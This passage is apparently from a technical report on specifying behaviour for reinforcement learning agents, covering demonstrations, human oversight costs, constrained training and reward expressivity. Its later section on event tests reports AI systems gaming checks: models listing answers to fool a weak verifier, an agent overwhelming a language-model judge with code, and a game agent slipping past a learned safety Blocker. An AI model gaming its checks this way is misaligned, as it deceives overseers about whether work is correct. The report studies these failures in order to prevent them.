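| A constrained run takes 50 million steps instead of 10 million | Never |

The last row uses the length of Roy and colleagues' run in OpenWorld, their larger environment. At the same speed, a run that long would take 100 hours, so each round would cost $160, compared with $121 for demonstrations.

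An AI model could replace the tester. If its labels were free, this would save only the tester's $100 a round, but that would be enough to make comparisons $180 cheaper than constraints, however many rounds were run. If a tester still spent an hour per round checking a sample of the model's choices, constraints would be cheaper from the tenth round on.

The example gives every method the same number of rounds, which is unlikely in practice. It also leaves out differences in results, such as how closely each agent meets the 90% target for the marker.

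Collecting demonstrations takes much more work for a robot than for a game character. Bıyık writes that adapting a general-purpose robot model to a new task usually takes hundreds of high-quality demonstrations, which an expert records by operating the robot remotely. At three minutes each, 300 demonstrations would take 15 hours. Setup can also be expensive because, as Roy points out, engineers may first have to build a virtual-reality simulation or a device that lets the operator feel what the robot touches.

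Comparisons avoid this work but require many more answers. Choosing the most informative questions reduces the number of answers needed, but the program has to solve an optimisation problem before each question. Bıyık's group therefore developed a method that prepares a varied batch of questions at once.

### Hours spent watching the agent

Live supervision is harder to budget for, because the hours depend on how often the agent gets into trouble. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tried to train agents on three Atari games without a single catastrophe. They chose a catastrophe for each game:

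- In Pong, the agent's paddle moves close to the bottom of the screen.
- In Space Invaders, the agent shoots its own defensive barriers.
- In Road Runner, the character dies on the first level, usually by touching the Coyote that chases it.

For the first four and a half hours of training, a researcher watched every frame of the slowed-down game. Whenever the agent was about to cause a catastrophe, the researcher replaced its action with a safe one, and the agent received a penalty. A neural network called the Blocker then learned to imitate these decisions and took over for another 12 to 24 hours of training at full speed.

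In Pong and Space Invaders, the agents caused no catastrophes and still learned to play well. The Pong Blocker also worked on agents with other designs, including one trained to seek out the forbidden zone, so people didn't have to repeat the hours of watching for each new agent.

However, the Blocker had to stay in place, because agents that received penalties without being blocked never stopped causing catastrophes. Saunders and colleagues attribute this result in Pong to forgetting. After an agent has avoided the forbidden zone for a while, further training can erase what it learned about the penalty, and it has to enter the zone again to relearn the penalty.

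Road Runner was harder because an agent that dies at the right moment replays part of the first level, where it earns more points than on the second. An early Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this. After 16 million frames, the agent found another way. It ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the Coyote. The Blocker failed to detect the danger, probably because this position looked unlike its training examples, and the death rate rose almost to that of an unsupervised agent.

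The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the Blocker's 20,000 training frames. The retrained Blocker reduced deaths from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 for an unsupervised agent, but didn't achieve the aim of zero deaths.

Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time as

time = seconds per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

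In Pong, the overseer took 0.8 seconds per observation, the agent attempted a catastrophe once every 166 observations, and the Blocker learned from 120 examples. Multiplying these gives about 4.4 hours of oversight, or roughly $90 at the tester's wage.

The time was this short only because an untrained agent often heads for the forbidden zone. Once the agent has learned to avoid the zone, about 100,000 observations pass between attempts to enter it. Collecting 120 examples from such an agent would take about 110 days of continuous watching and cost around $53,000. In Montezuma's Revenge, where walking off a ledge could count as the catastrophe, an agent might need 100 million frames to reach every room that has a ledge. Saunders and colleagues estimate that overseeing the agent would take a person at least a year.

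A more careful agent therefore takes more human time to supervise. The researchers suggest using agents that look for catastrophes early in training, and calling the overseer only when the agent approaches danger or enters an unfamiliar area. The second idea requires a program that never misses a new kind of danger, which is close to the problem the Blocker was meant to solve.

These results don't show that having a person watch takes less work than writing rules. A designer who can read the paddle's position could forbid the zone in Pong with one line of code. Saunders and colleagues object that hand-written rules don't scale to complex settings with many kinds of accident. But their Blocker had the most trouble in the game with the most varied catastrophes, and it succeeded in games where they had deliberately chosen simple catastrophes.

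### Replacing corrections with code

Programs can now make many of the corrections that people used to make during training. In HIL-SERL, a method for training robots on real hardware, a person watches the robot and takes control when it goes wrong. *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) compared HIL-SERL with three methods that automate part of this work. The comparison used a single robot arm trained on five tasks, including plugging in a USB connector and folding a towel.

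| Method | Average success after training | Training steps under human control |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 83.7% | 54.0% |
| UniIntervene | 83.7% | 18.8% |
| AutoSERL | 73.7% | 14.3% |
| UniIntervene++ | 89.7% | 0.8% |

In UniIntervene++, a scheduler repeatedly chooses which of three controllers will move the arm. One is the policy in training, another steers the gripper back to the path of a successful demonstration, and the third is a program that carries out a task plan using estimated object positions. The scheduler learns from the results of its choices and loses some reward each time it uses either of the two assisting controllers. It also has to let the policy work without help at regular intervals, because a reliable assistant could otherwise leave the policy with too little practice.

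UniIntervene++ used far less human control than HIL-SERL. The longest training run, for a task of moving a ring, took 131 minutes. On this task, a person controlled 39% of the steps with HIL-SERL, equivalent to about 51 minutes of such a run, and 0.3% with UniIntervene++, or about 24 seconds.

However, these percentages exclude the time a person spends watching. Someone had to be ready to take over if the arm did something unsafe, so the run could occupy a person for all 131 minutes. They also exclude the work of preparing the task program. When Lin and colleagues removed that program and allowed no human corrections, success fell to zero on both tasks they tested. Much of the saving therefore came from having people write code beforehand instead of working during training.

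### Mistakes in written specifications

Code written beforehand may also need redesign. Rani and colleagues cite *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) for the finding that even reinforcement learning experts write reward functions with oversights and inaccuracies. The paper's subtitle lists two faults, overfitting and invalid task specifications. An overfitted reward function works in the conditions the engineer tested but may fail in others, so changing the algorithm can require a redesign.

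Rani and colleagues studied people without AI expertise. Fifteen participants watched videos of simple tasks, such as a robot moving a suitcase, and specified each behaviour in two ways. They stated a goal by listing the facts that should be true at the end, and wrote a reward function by filling in a table with scores for taking particular actions while particular facts were true. The researchers then ran two variations with new participants.

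| Version | Participants | Correct goals | Correct reward functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 15 | 18% | 47% |
| Videos also showed when facts became false | 5 | 73% | 67% |
| One task, with scores for facts only | 15 | 67% | 67% |

In the original version, participants often listed facts that were true only partway through the task. For example, they might include "the robot is holding the suitcase", although the robot had put it down by the end of the video. Clearer videos removed most of these errors.

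Participants still strongly preferred goals. In the original version, 87% found them easier to specify. Reward functions took 81% longer to write and imposed a higher workload (12.7 on a 20-point scale, compared with 9.4 for goals). A separate group of 15 predicted behaviour from finished specifications about equally well with goals (93% correct) and reward functions (91%).

The samples are too small to show that people are equally good at both. The tasks were also easy, with six or seven facts and no randomness, and nobody had to specify a rate such as 1% of steps in lava. The researchers calculated the best behaviour exactly instead of training an agent.

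Even so, about a third of the specifications were wrong in the better versions. If each attempt had a two-in-three chance of being correct, a designer would need 1.5 attempts on average. With the original videos, the 18% success rate for goals would mean an average of 5.6 attempts. Better instructions may therefore save more redesigns than switching to a different kind of specification.

### Fewer weights to tune

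The strongest evidence that constraints reduce redesign comes from walking robots. In *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) write that engineers usually give such robots many reward terms, often ten or more, and often spend several months tuning the weights. The paper keeps three terms, which reward following speed commands, using little torque and moving smoothly, and expresses the other requirements as 11 constraints. Six of these limit how often an event occurs, such as the body touching the ground, and five limit an average, such as the speed of a foot while it is on the ground.

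The researchers trained controllers for six four-legged robots and one two-legged robot, with masses from 11 to 135 kg. Of the three weights, only the torque weight needed tuning for each robot. The program corrected this weight for the robot's mass, but the part they set by hand still ranged from 0.001 to 0.03.

The constraints needed some adjustment too:

- The program could read the limits on joint speed and torque from the file that describes each robot.
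- The researchers set the limits on body height, foot clearance and foot height according to the robot's size.
- For Atlas, the two-legged robot, they also chose a range for the hip joints by watching videos of it walking, and allowed its feet to slip slightly faster.

These limits are easier to choose than weights because they have physical meanings. An engineer who wants a robot to lift its feet at least 7 cm can enter that number. Kim and colleagues also made a robot bound instead of trot by changing the timing in its gait constraint, without changing the reward weights.

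The method enforces the limits with a logarithmic barrier instead of Lagrange multipliers. For each constraint, it adds log(d − J)/t to the objective, where J is the current cost, d is the limit and t controls how steep the barrier is. The term changes little while the cost is well below the limit but falls sharply as the cost approaches it. A constraint that the robot easily meets therefore has almost no effect, and engineers can leave it in place for every robot.

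A barrier normally requires a policy that already meets the limits, which an untrained robot doesn't have. The program therefore uses a temporary limit slightly above the current cost:

temporary limit = max(d, J + αd)

If the permitted rate of body contact is 2.5%, the untrained robot's rate is 40%, and α is 0.02, the temporary limit is 40.05%. This limit falls as the robot improves, until it reaches 2.5%.

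The settings t and α still need some tuning. When the researchers raised α tenfold in a test, the robot's average unwanted body motion rose to 0.44, above its limit of 0.35. Raising t tenfold had a similar effect. Roy and colleagues' experiments also required some tuning.

Training required modest computation and ran on a computer with one consumer graphics card. It took about 24 hours for a controller with access to information from the simulator, then 8 hours for a second controller that imitated the first using only the robot's own sensors. A single network predicted all 11 costs, which kept the additional computation small.

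### Longer training and fewer redesigns

Roy concedes that constrained training takes longer but argues that designers recover the time through fewer redesigns. At 500,000 steps an hour, the 3 million steps that Roy and colleagues used for each hand-weighted agent take 6 hours, and the 10 million they used with five constraints take 20. At the worked example's prices, the extra 14 hours cost $14. Avoiding one round of reward engineering saves 6 hours of computation and an hour of the engineer's time, or $66 in total, which more than covers the extra cost.

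The argument is weaker if the designer mainly cares how soon the agent is ready. The constrained run takes 14 hours longer, and each avoided redesign saves only 7, so the designer has to avoid two to break even. The designer also has to avoid two if training uses a physical robot that costs $50 an hour. But the saving could be much larger for a designer who would otherwise search systematically for the weights. At the example's prices, the unsuccessful 343-run search would have cost about $2,060 in computation alone.

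Roy also argues for keeping people involved during training. Redesign takes a lot of resources partly because the agent usually trains to the end before anyone changes the reward function, whereas a person who steps in earlier can make corrections during the run. Stepping in early can also help with written constraints. Brodeur's vehicles were driving the wrong way within a few hours, so anyone watching could have stopped the run and added the missing test. But watching every run is impractical when a project has hundreds in progress at once. Roy describes a method that compares each new policy with one people have already checked and flags large differences, so engineers only have to inspect the unusual cases.

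## How reliably the trained agent keeps to the specification

A studio that says its game character keeps to the 1% limit on lava might be making any of three separate claims: that the measured rate was below 1% at the end of training, that it stays below 1% in every episode, or that it will stay below 1% on new maps. Lagrangian training directly optimises only for a low average rate during training. All three claims also depend on the test for lava being correct.

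### When multipliers lose their meaning

Training can enforce a limit only if a higher multiplier puts more pressure on the matching behaviour. GRPO can break that link, as described earlier, if the program standardises the weighted total of reward and costs within each group of attempts. Girgis and colleagues show that each part j then gets the effective weight

λⱼ × σⱼ / σ_S

where σⱼ is the spread (standard deviation) of that part within the group and σ_S is the spread of the total.

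Suppose reaching the goal earns 1 point, and the goal has a weight of 0.9 and lava a weight of 0.1. The lava cost has a spread of 0.5 in each of two groups and is unrelated to success.

| Group | Goal, total standardised | Lava, total standardised | Goal, parts standardised | Lava, parts standardised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the attempts reach the goal | 0.99 | 0.11 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| All attempts reach the goal | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |

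When all attempts succeed, their totals differ only because of lava. Dividing by the small spread of these totals then magnifies the lava weight tenfold. The division scales every part of the total equally within a group, but the spread differs between groups and changes as the agent improves, so the same multipliers can have very different effects from one update to the next.

Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that their fix, which standardises each part separately, doesn't exactly preserve the original Lagrangian objective, so the case for it is largely experimental.

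In the gridworld, the agent earned a reward only for reaching the goal. Its battery lost 5% of its charge per step and regained 20% per step while the agent stood still. A charge below 10% counted as a violation. Without the repair, the violation rates for lava and low battery soon fell almost to zero and stayed there, even though both multipliers were small. With the repair, the rates rose towards their 1% limits because the agent made use of the permitted violations to reach the goal.

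The designer allowed a 1% rate of lava contact so that the character could take a useful risk. A rate near zero is therefore not necessarily better compliance. In further runs with fixed weights but without the repair, a lava weight of just 0.01 cut contact almost to its minimum. With the repair, contact fell gradually as the weight rose.

### Average limits and single episodes

A limit on an average rate allows bad episodes if enough good ones balance them. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, illustrate this with a very small problem. At each step, an agent can go left, which earns one point and causes one unit of damage, or go right, which ends the episode. If average damage may not exceed 5, the best policy that ignores the past goes left with a probability of 5/6 at every step. Its average damage is exactly 5, but single episodes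 vary widely:

| Damage in the episode | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| None | 16.7% |
| 1 to 5 | 49.8% |
| 6 to 20 | 31.3% |
| More than 20 | 2.2% |

A third of the episodes exceed 5. A stricter constraint requires the total to stay within the limit with probability 1, which *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) writes as

P(total cost ≤ limit) = 1

The best policy under this constraint goes left five times and then right. It earns 5 points in every episode, the same as the other policy's average, so the stricter limit doesn't lower the average score here. But the agent has to remember how much damage it has caused. Castellano and colleagues prove that a policy based only on the current state can't always match the best one under such a limit, while a policy that also tracks the remaining damage budget can. The Arena agent that Roy and colleagues trained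 has similar information because it observes its event counts, but its training enforces its limits only on average.

Castellano and colleagues also calculate the smallest budget k that makes an action a safe in state s:

k(s, a) = max over possible s′ of [ damage + min over a′ of k(s′, a′) ]

The maximum accounts for the worst outcome of the action, and the minimum is based on the agent then acting as safely as it can. The program rules out an action that needs a budget of 3 if the character has only 2 left.

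To find these budgets, the program has to learn which outcomes are possible but not how likely they are. A guarantee for every episode therefore requires enough experience to discover rare accidents. On a map with 100 tiles and four actions, where every possible outcome has a probability of at least 10%, the paper's formula gives 143 samples for each action on each tile, or about 57,000 in total, for 95% confidence. If the rarest outcome had a probability of 0.1%, the total would be about 5.7 million.

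*Saute RL* (2022) aims for the same kind of guarantee. In theory, it gives any violation an infinite penalty, but in practice it uses a large finite one. This usually approximates the right policy but may not in some settings.

A designer can instead tighten the average limit. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) shows that meeting a safety probability on average doesn't ensure safety throughout an episode, but that adding a suitable margin to the requirement can ensure it up to a chosen number of steps. Suppose the designer wants 99% of 100-step episodes to contain no lava contact. Limiting contact to 0.01% of steps would be enough, because episodes would then average at most 0.01 contacts, and at most 1% of them could contain any. That limit is a hundred times stricter than the original 1%.

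Safe RLHF limits the average cost of a model's answers, so safe answers, which have negative costs, can offset unsafe ones. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this problem "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their example, costs of −10 and 5 average −2.5, which meets a limit of zero. In one experiment, they started with a language model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Further training with that limit did not make it safer.

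Their remedy replaces each answer's cost with max(cost, 0), so that safe answers count as zero. The average in the example becomes 2.5, and training penalises the unsafe answer. In the experiment, this reduced the number of answers that the cost model judged unsafe. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* applies the same function to the average instead, which gives max(−2.5, 0) = 0 and no penalty. The paper acknowledges that its method enforces safety only on average, and argues that a limit on every answer would make training brittle.

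### How many clean episodes support a 1% limit

Suppose the designer wants at most 1% of episodes to contain a failure, such as a long walk through lava. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of n clean episodes in a row would be 0.99ⁿ. This falls below 5% at n = 299, so about 300 clean episodes support the limit with 95% confidence. As a rule of thumb, n clean episodes support a limit of 3/n at the same confidence level.

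| Failures in the test | Episodes needed for a 1% limit |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |

Supporting the claim that an agent fails less than 0.1% of the time would take about 3,000 clean episodes, meaning episodes without a failure. The regular checks that Roy and colleagues made during training were very small by this standard. Ten clean episodes support only the claim that an agent fails less than 26% of the time. Fifty clean episodes support a limit of about 6%, but their fifty came from five separately trained agents. The 1,000 episodes they used for each hand-weighted agent could support a limit of 0.3% if none had a failure.

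Short tests are especially likely to miss rare disasters. The earlier character spends an average of 1% of its time in lava because it spends half of one episode in 50 there. A test of ten episodes has an 82% chance of including none of these bad episodes, compared with about 0.2% for a test of 300. Extra steps within an episode don't replace extra episodes, because a character that has wandered into a lava field is likely to still be there at the next step.

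Agents that meet the limit can also fail the test. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of completing 299 clean episodes. If a designer responds by testing many agents and keeping one that passes, that agent may have passed by luck. When 20 agents all have a true failure rate of 1%, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes, so the chosen agent needs a new test.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) builds such a check into training for language models. It follows an approach that tests a trained candidate on held-out data and returns no model if the candidate fails. According to the paper, Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to satisfy its limit.

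### From training problems to new ones

All of these calculations assume that the test episodes resemble those the agent will meet later. Girgis and colleagues show what can happen when the problems change. They trained language models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with a reward for short answers. At least 99% of answers had to follow the required format, and 99% had to give a valid whole number. The limit for correctness depended on each model's ability. All the models met their limits on the training problems, but most fell short on new ones.

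| Parameters | Correctness required | Repaired GRPO, new problems | Unrepaired GRPO | GDPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 75% | 71.2% | 64.0% | 62.9% | 60.4% |
| 3 billion | 90% | 80.2% | 75.1% | 77.0% | 64.2% |
| 7 billion | 95% | 88.7% | 73.1% | 76.8% | 89.1% |

GDPO standardises each part separately but doesn't use these constraints. PPO-Lagrangian enforces them with a different algorithm that also trains a critic. At 7 billion parameters, GDPO's answers averaged 127 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 257 for repaired GRPO, but GDPO's answers were wrong more often. The constraint on correctness therefore limited how much accuracy the model gave up for brevity. It didn't guarantee the required accuracy on new problems, where results fell 4 to 10 percentage points short.

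The formatting results were closer to the target. The two larger models followed the format in 98.7% and 98.9% of new answers, and the smallest followed it in 95.3%. Even a simple requirement that a program can check exactly may therefore need a margin.

### Driving beyond the demonstrations

The driving experiment by Girgis and colleagues combines constraints and demonstrations. They first trained a vision-language model to copy human driving, using 83 hours recorded in Japan and about 92,000 scenes from the NAVSIM benchmark. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on about 11,000 other NAVSIM scenes. The model plans four seconds of driving at a time.

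The test had 450 difficult real scenes and 5,462 synthetic ones, in which the car starts from a disturbed position or heading and must correct its course. A plan scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the drivable area, drives in the wrong direction or disobeys a traffic light, unless the human driver did the same. Otherwise, the score is a weighted average of progress, time to collision, lane keeping and two measures of comfort. For example, a car that makes half the possible progress but is otherwise perfect scores 0.84.

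Training directly on this score gives the model little to learn from when a violation reduces the whole score to zero. The researchers therefore used the weighted average as the reward and set constraints on collisions, drivable area and driving direction, each with a target of 99% compliance. They set no constraint for traffic lights because the model already obeyed them almost always.

| Method | Score, real | Score, synthetic | Drivable area, real | Drivable area, synthetic | Average distance from human path |
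|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.651 | 0.444 | 0.789 | 0.756 | 2.54 |
| GRPO on the full score | 0.612 | 0.381 | 0.800 | 0.759 | 6.90 |
| GRPO with hand-tuned weights, parts standardised | 0.623 | 0.385 | 0.765 | 0.731 | 3.50 |
| Constrained GRPO, unrepaired | 0.743 | 0.436 | 0.887 | 0.784 | 3.34 |
| Constrained GRPO, repaired | 0.774 | 0.516 | 0.928 | 0.830 | 3.36 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.737 | 0.536 | 0.891 | 0.812 | 4.56 |

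Every reinforcement learning method without constraints scored below the imitating model it started from, with cars making more progress but causing more collisions. Constraints prevented this trade-off, and the repair also helped. Without the repair, the multiplier for the drivable area rose almost to its maximum, but training kept increasing progress and still missed the target. With it, compliance improved within about 1,000 training steps, and when collisions later became more frequent, their multiplier rose in turn.

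With the repaired version, the car still left the drivable area in 7.2% of real test scenes and 17% of synthetic ones, although the target allowed only 1%. It avoided collisions in 95.7% of real scenes and 85.3% of synthetic ones.

PPO-Lagrangian did better on the synthetic scenes. It caused fewer collisions and made less progress, so a more cautious policy may explain its advantage. On the real scenes, it scored 0.037 lower than repaired GRPO. With 450 scenes, chance can shift each average by about 0.02, so this gap is weak evidence that either method is better. Girgis and colleagues report no range across training runs for the driving scores, but their gain of 0.123 over imitation is much larger than the sampling error.

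The comparison shows that constrained training can improve a driving model that has already learned from people. It can't show that constraints work better than demonstrations, because the constrained model started from the imitating one and was penalised during training for moving too far from that model's behaviour. The constrained model also had extra scenes and direct feedback on its violations, which the imitating model lacked. A fairer comparison would include an imitating model trained on those extra scenes and a constrained model that had never copied a human driver.

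The score also favours constrained training, because three of the four events that reduce it to zero were also the constraints used in training. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (2026) examines whether NAVSIM's score remains a valid measure of driving once planners train on it. The increase in distance from the human path, from 2.54 to 3.36, is inconclusive. Another path may be just as safe, but the human driver may also have had reasons for theirs that none of the tests measure.

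### Patients the agent never met

Sometimes the agent cannot observe what has changed. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) tested eight constrained algorithms on simulated people with diabetes. The agent recommended insulin and meals based on glucose readings and other observations, but it could not directly observe how sensitive a patient was to insulin. For each combination of three diabetes settings and three age groups, the researchers trained the agent on one patient and tested it on others.

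Seven algorithms kept the training patients' glucose in the healthy range 83% to 89% of the time, meeting the requirement of more than 80%. All seven missed it on new patients, falling to between 74% and 78%, a loss of about 8 to 13 percentage points that could not be seen in the training results. The eighth algorithm had not learned to control glucose even for the training patients. Training on a single patient makes this a severe test, and the longer test episodes, seven days instead of one, may have added to the loss.

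The researchers then added a shield that predicts glucose levels and makes risky recommendations less likely. This raised the time in range by up to 14 points without any retraining. It worked less consistently for patients without an insulin pump, and some of them had larger swings in glucose. Because the shield doesn't rule out risky recommendations, it can't offer the guarantee of a shield that uses an accurate model to block actions.

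### Event tests that agents pass in unintended ways

An agent can meet its limit in every episode and still behave badly if the test is wrong. If a test for lava misses half of all contacts at random, a measured rate of 1% means a true rate of 2%. If it misses every contact made while jumping, the agent can jump through lava without raising the measured rate.

Recent cases come mostly from language models trained with verifiable rewards, where a program checks each answer. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) describes puzzles in which a model has to infer a rule from examples, such as "trains carrying red cars go east". Some models instead listed the direction of each train, which satisfied a checker that tested only whether every train had the right label. A stricter checker also tested the answer on a logically equivalent puzzle, where a general rule still works but a list of particular trains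 doesn't. In controlled runs, training with the first checker produced the shortcut, and training with the stricter one eliminated it.

*Gaia2* (2026), which presents a benchmark for AI agents, reports a different exploit that appeared when the benchmark's checker was used as a reward. On search tasks, where one correct action was enough to succeed, an agent learned to fill that action with increasingly complex code. The code overwhelmed the language model that judged part of the answer, so the model accepted wrong answers. Adding a check on the style of the answer stopped the exploit.

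A checker's error rate before training may reveal little about the errors it will make once training begins. For example, a model that answers honestly might be right 60% of the time, while a shortcut that is always wrong might pass the check 90% of the time.

| Share of answers using the shortcut | Average reward | Correct answers | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.603 | 59.4% | 0.9% |
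| 50% | 0.75 | 30% | 45% |
| 100% | 0.9 | 0% | 90% |

The shortcut earns more reward, so training favours it, and an error that at first affected fewer than 1% of answers comes to affect most of them. Random errors are less dangerous, because if a checker accepts a random 5% of wrong answers, a model still earns more by answering correctly.

Experiments show the pattern in the table. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a language model's reward from a faulty checker rose while its answers became less correct, until the researchers added a correction based on audits. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) compares faulty checkers with an exact one. Training with one overly lenient checker led to a lower true reward in every repeated run, though the difference was not statistically significant in all of them. A second lenient checker, built differently, led to worse exploitation.

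Designers can look for such faults before training. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) uses fuzzing, which feeds a program many unusual inputs to find errors. In a coding task, a checker that accepts printed output as proof of success may reward a program that doesn't implement the required function. A game designer could likewise try to cross lava by jumping, sliding or standing on the edge of a tile, and see whether the test registers each contact. These checks find only the exploits that the designer or the fuzzing program tries, so someone still has to watch the trained agent.

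A better grader also helps when no exact test exists. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models on medical and scientific questions, using a language model to grade each answer against a list of criteria. With a weak grader, the training score rose sharply, while the score from a panel of reference graders improved much less and then levelled off. With a stronger grader, the two scores stayed close, though the panel still rejected 15% to 28% of the criteria that the grader had newly marked as met.

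### Judges who disagree or make mistakes

Human judgements can also be a faulty specification. Peng and colleagues note that annotators may introduce their own biases when they have to balance helpfulness against harm. Safe RLHF asks about helpfulness and harm separately so that annotators don't have to choose the balance, but they can still disagree about what counts as harmful.

Suppose 60% of testers prefer a fast clip of the game character and 40% prefer a careful one. The reward model described earlier fits these choices best when the fast clip's total predicted reward exceeds the careful clip's by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. It would learn the same difference if every tester were nearly undecided and chose the fast clip 60% of the time. In both cases, an agent that maximises the predicted reward always plays fast, even if the 40% strongly object. More comparisons would estimate the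 60% more precisely but would not measure how strongly either side feels.

Taking a majority vote among testers reduces independent mistakes. If each tester is right 80% of the time, a majority of three is right about 90% of the time and a majority of five about 94%, though this takes three and five times as much testing. Voting doesn't cancel out shared mistakes, such as the Atari contractors' preference for promising-looking exploration.

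If the camera hides part of the path, every tester could make the same mistake. For example, if a wall blocks the view of a lava field, they may all prefer a clip in which the character runs through the lava, because the character appears to arrive sooner. Showing the number of lava contacts beside each clip would help more than hiring extra testers, but a designer who can count those contacts already has an event test.

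## Which behaviours each approach can express

A designer may fail to specify a behaviour because the chosen kind of specification can't represent it, or because nobody knows how to write it down in that form. Much of reinforcement learning rests on the reward hypothesis, the idea that every goal amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number. Roy and colleagues point out that even if the hypothesis is true, the right reward function for a complex behaviour may be too complicated for anyone to work out.

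### Tasks that no single reward captures

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) examined the reward hypothesis for Markov rewards, which depend only on the current state, the action and the next state. They considered three ways to describe a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of individual runs. For each, they proved that there are tasks no Markov reward function can express.

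The main example has two states and two actions, and the same pattern can occur in a game. Suppose the character passes through two rooms, each with a red door and a blue door that lead to the same place. The designer wants it to use one door of each colour, in either order. Let r₁ and b₁ be the rewards for the red and blue doors in the first room, and r₂ and b₂ those in the second.

| Doors used | Acceptable? | Total reward |
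|---|---|---|
| Red, then blue | Yes | r₁ + b₂ |
| Blue, then red | Yes | b₁ + r₂ |
| Red, then red | No | r₁ + r₂ |
| Blue, then blue | No | b₁ + b₂ |

The two acceptable totals add up to the same number as the two unacceptable ones, so the acceptable totals can't both be higher than both unacceptable ones. For example, if r₁ and b₂ are 1 and the other rewards are 0, "red, then blue" earns 2, but "blue, then red" earns 0, which is less than either unacceptable route earns.

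*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives an exact condition under which a set of policies can be the complete set of best policies for some reward function. The designer must be able to list the permitted actions for each state separately, and every policy that follows the lists must be acceptable. Here, both colours would have to be on both lists, which would also permit two red doors. Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021), in a blog post with the same title as their paper, describe a similar task, going all the way round a grid either clockwise or anticlockwise. Whether a clockwise step is right depends on which way the agent was already moving, which can't be determined from its position.

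The condition also shows why designers can often avoid the problem. A designer who is content with "red, then blue" alone can give 0 for those two doors and −1 for the others. A single reward function fails here only because the designer wants to leave the choice open, perhaps because one of the routes will be blocked on some maps. Changing maps can also cause another problem. Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a suitable reward function in each of several environments without having one that works in all of them.

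They also tested how common such tasks are. In small environments, typically with four states and three actions, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting. In nearly every setting, no reward function could express some of the sets, and the share that could be expressed fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. However, designers don't choose acceptable policies at random, so these shares don't show how often the problem arises in practice.

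"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" gives an efficient algorithm that, for any finite environment, finds a reward function favouring the acceptable policies or establishes that none exists. The algorithm calculates how often each acceptable policy visits each state, does the same for policies that differ from an acceptable one by a single action, and solves for rewards that give the acceptable policies higher returns. The designer has to supply a complete model of the environment and a list of acceptable policies. A designer who has both has little need to train an agent, so the algorithm is more useful for studying reward functions than for designing them.

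### What thresholds add

Thresholds can express the two-door task, at least for policies that don't choose at random. The designer limits each colour to at most half of the doors used. Both acceptable routes meet the two limits, and each unacceptable route breaks one.

Miura (2023) proves in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* that, apart from degenerate cases, a reward function with several components can separate any set of deterministic policies from the other policies. Miura defines a policy as acceptable if each component reaches a lower bound, which closely resembles a set of constraints.

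The restriction to deterministic policies matters because a character that tosses a coin in each room uses red doors half the time on average, which meets both limits, but uses the same colour twice in half of its runs. Girgis and colleagues apply their indicator costs to complete runs instead of single steps, so a designer could catch this with a test that returns 1 when both doors had the same colour, and limit that result to 1% of runs. The character that tosses a coin would violate the test in 50% of runs.

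Thresholds can also require a mixture of actions. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* notes that no Markov reward makes playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy. With a limit of one third on each, an agent without memory has to play all three equally often. But an agent that remembers its last throw could meet the same limits by cycling through the three throws in order, which an opponent would soon learn to predict.

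In *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compared 17 ways of stating an objective. They count one as more expressive than another if, across all environments, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can, and some that the other can't. They use rankings because training rarely finds the best policy, so an objective should also distinguish better from worse among the rest.

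One result shows why some goals need a threshold. Suppose a designer wants a certain kind of run to occur at least half the time and doesn't care how much more often it occurs. A method that scores each run and averages the scores can't express this. It has to give such runs a high score to encourage them, and then a policy that produces them 90% of the time beats one that produces them 60% of the time. The designer has to apply the threshold after averaging, as a constraint does.

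The 17 methods don't include constraints by name, but constraints fit a family that Subramani and colleagues call outer multi-objective reinforcement learning. It calculates the expected totals of several rewards and then combines them with any function. For the game character, the function would return the expected total of the main reward if every event rate were within its limit, and a very low number otherwise.

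### Visiting A before B

Suppose the character has to speak to a guard before it enters a castle. If the state contains only the character's position, entering the castle looks the same whether or not it has spoken to the guard, so no test on a single step can check that it has.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) notes that the limits Abel and colleagues found apply to rewards defined on the same states as the environment. A designer can therefore avoid many of them by adding memory to the state. A reward machine does this with a small automaton that runs alongside the environment and determines the reward. For the castle, it needs one fact about the past:

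| Memory | Character reaches the guard | Character reaches the castle |
|---|---|---|
| Guard not yet visited | Change to "guard visited" | Change to "failed"; no reward |
| Guard visited | No change | Change to "finished"; reward of 1 |

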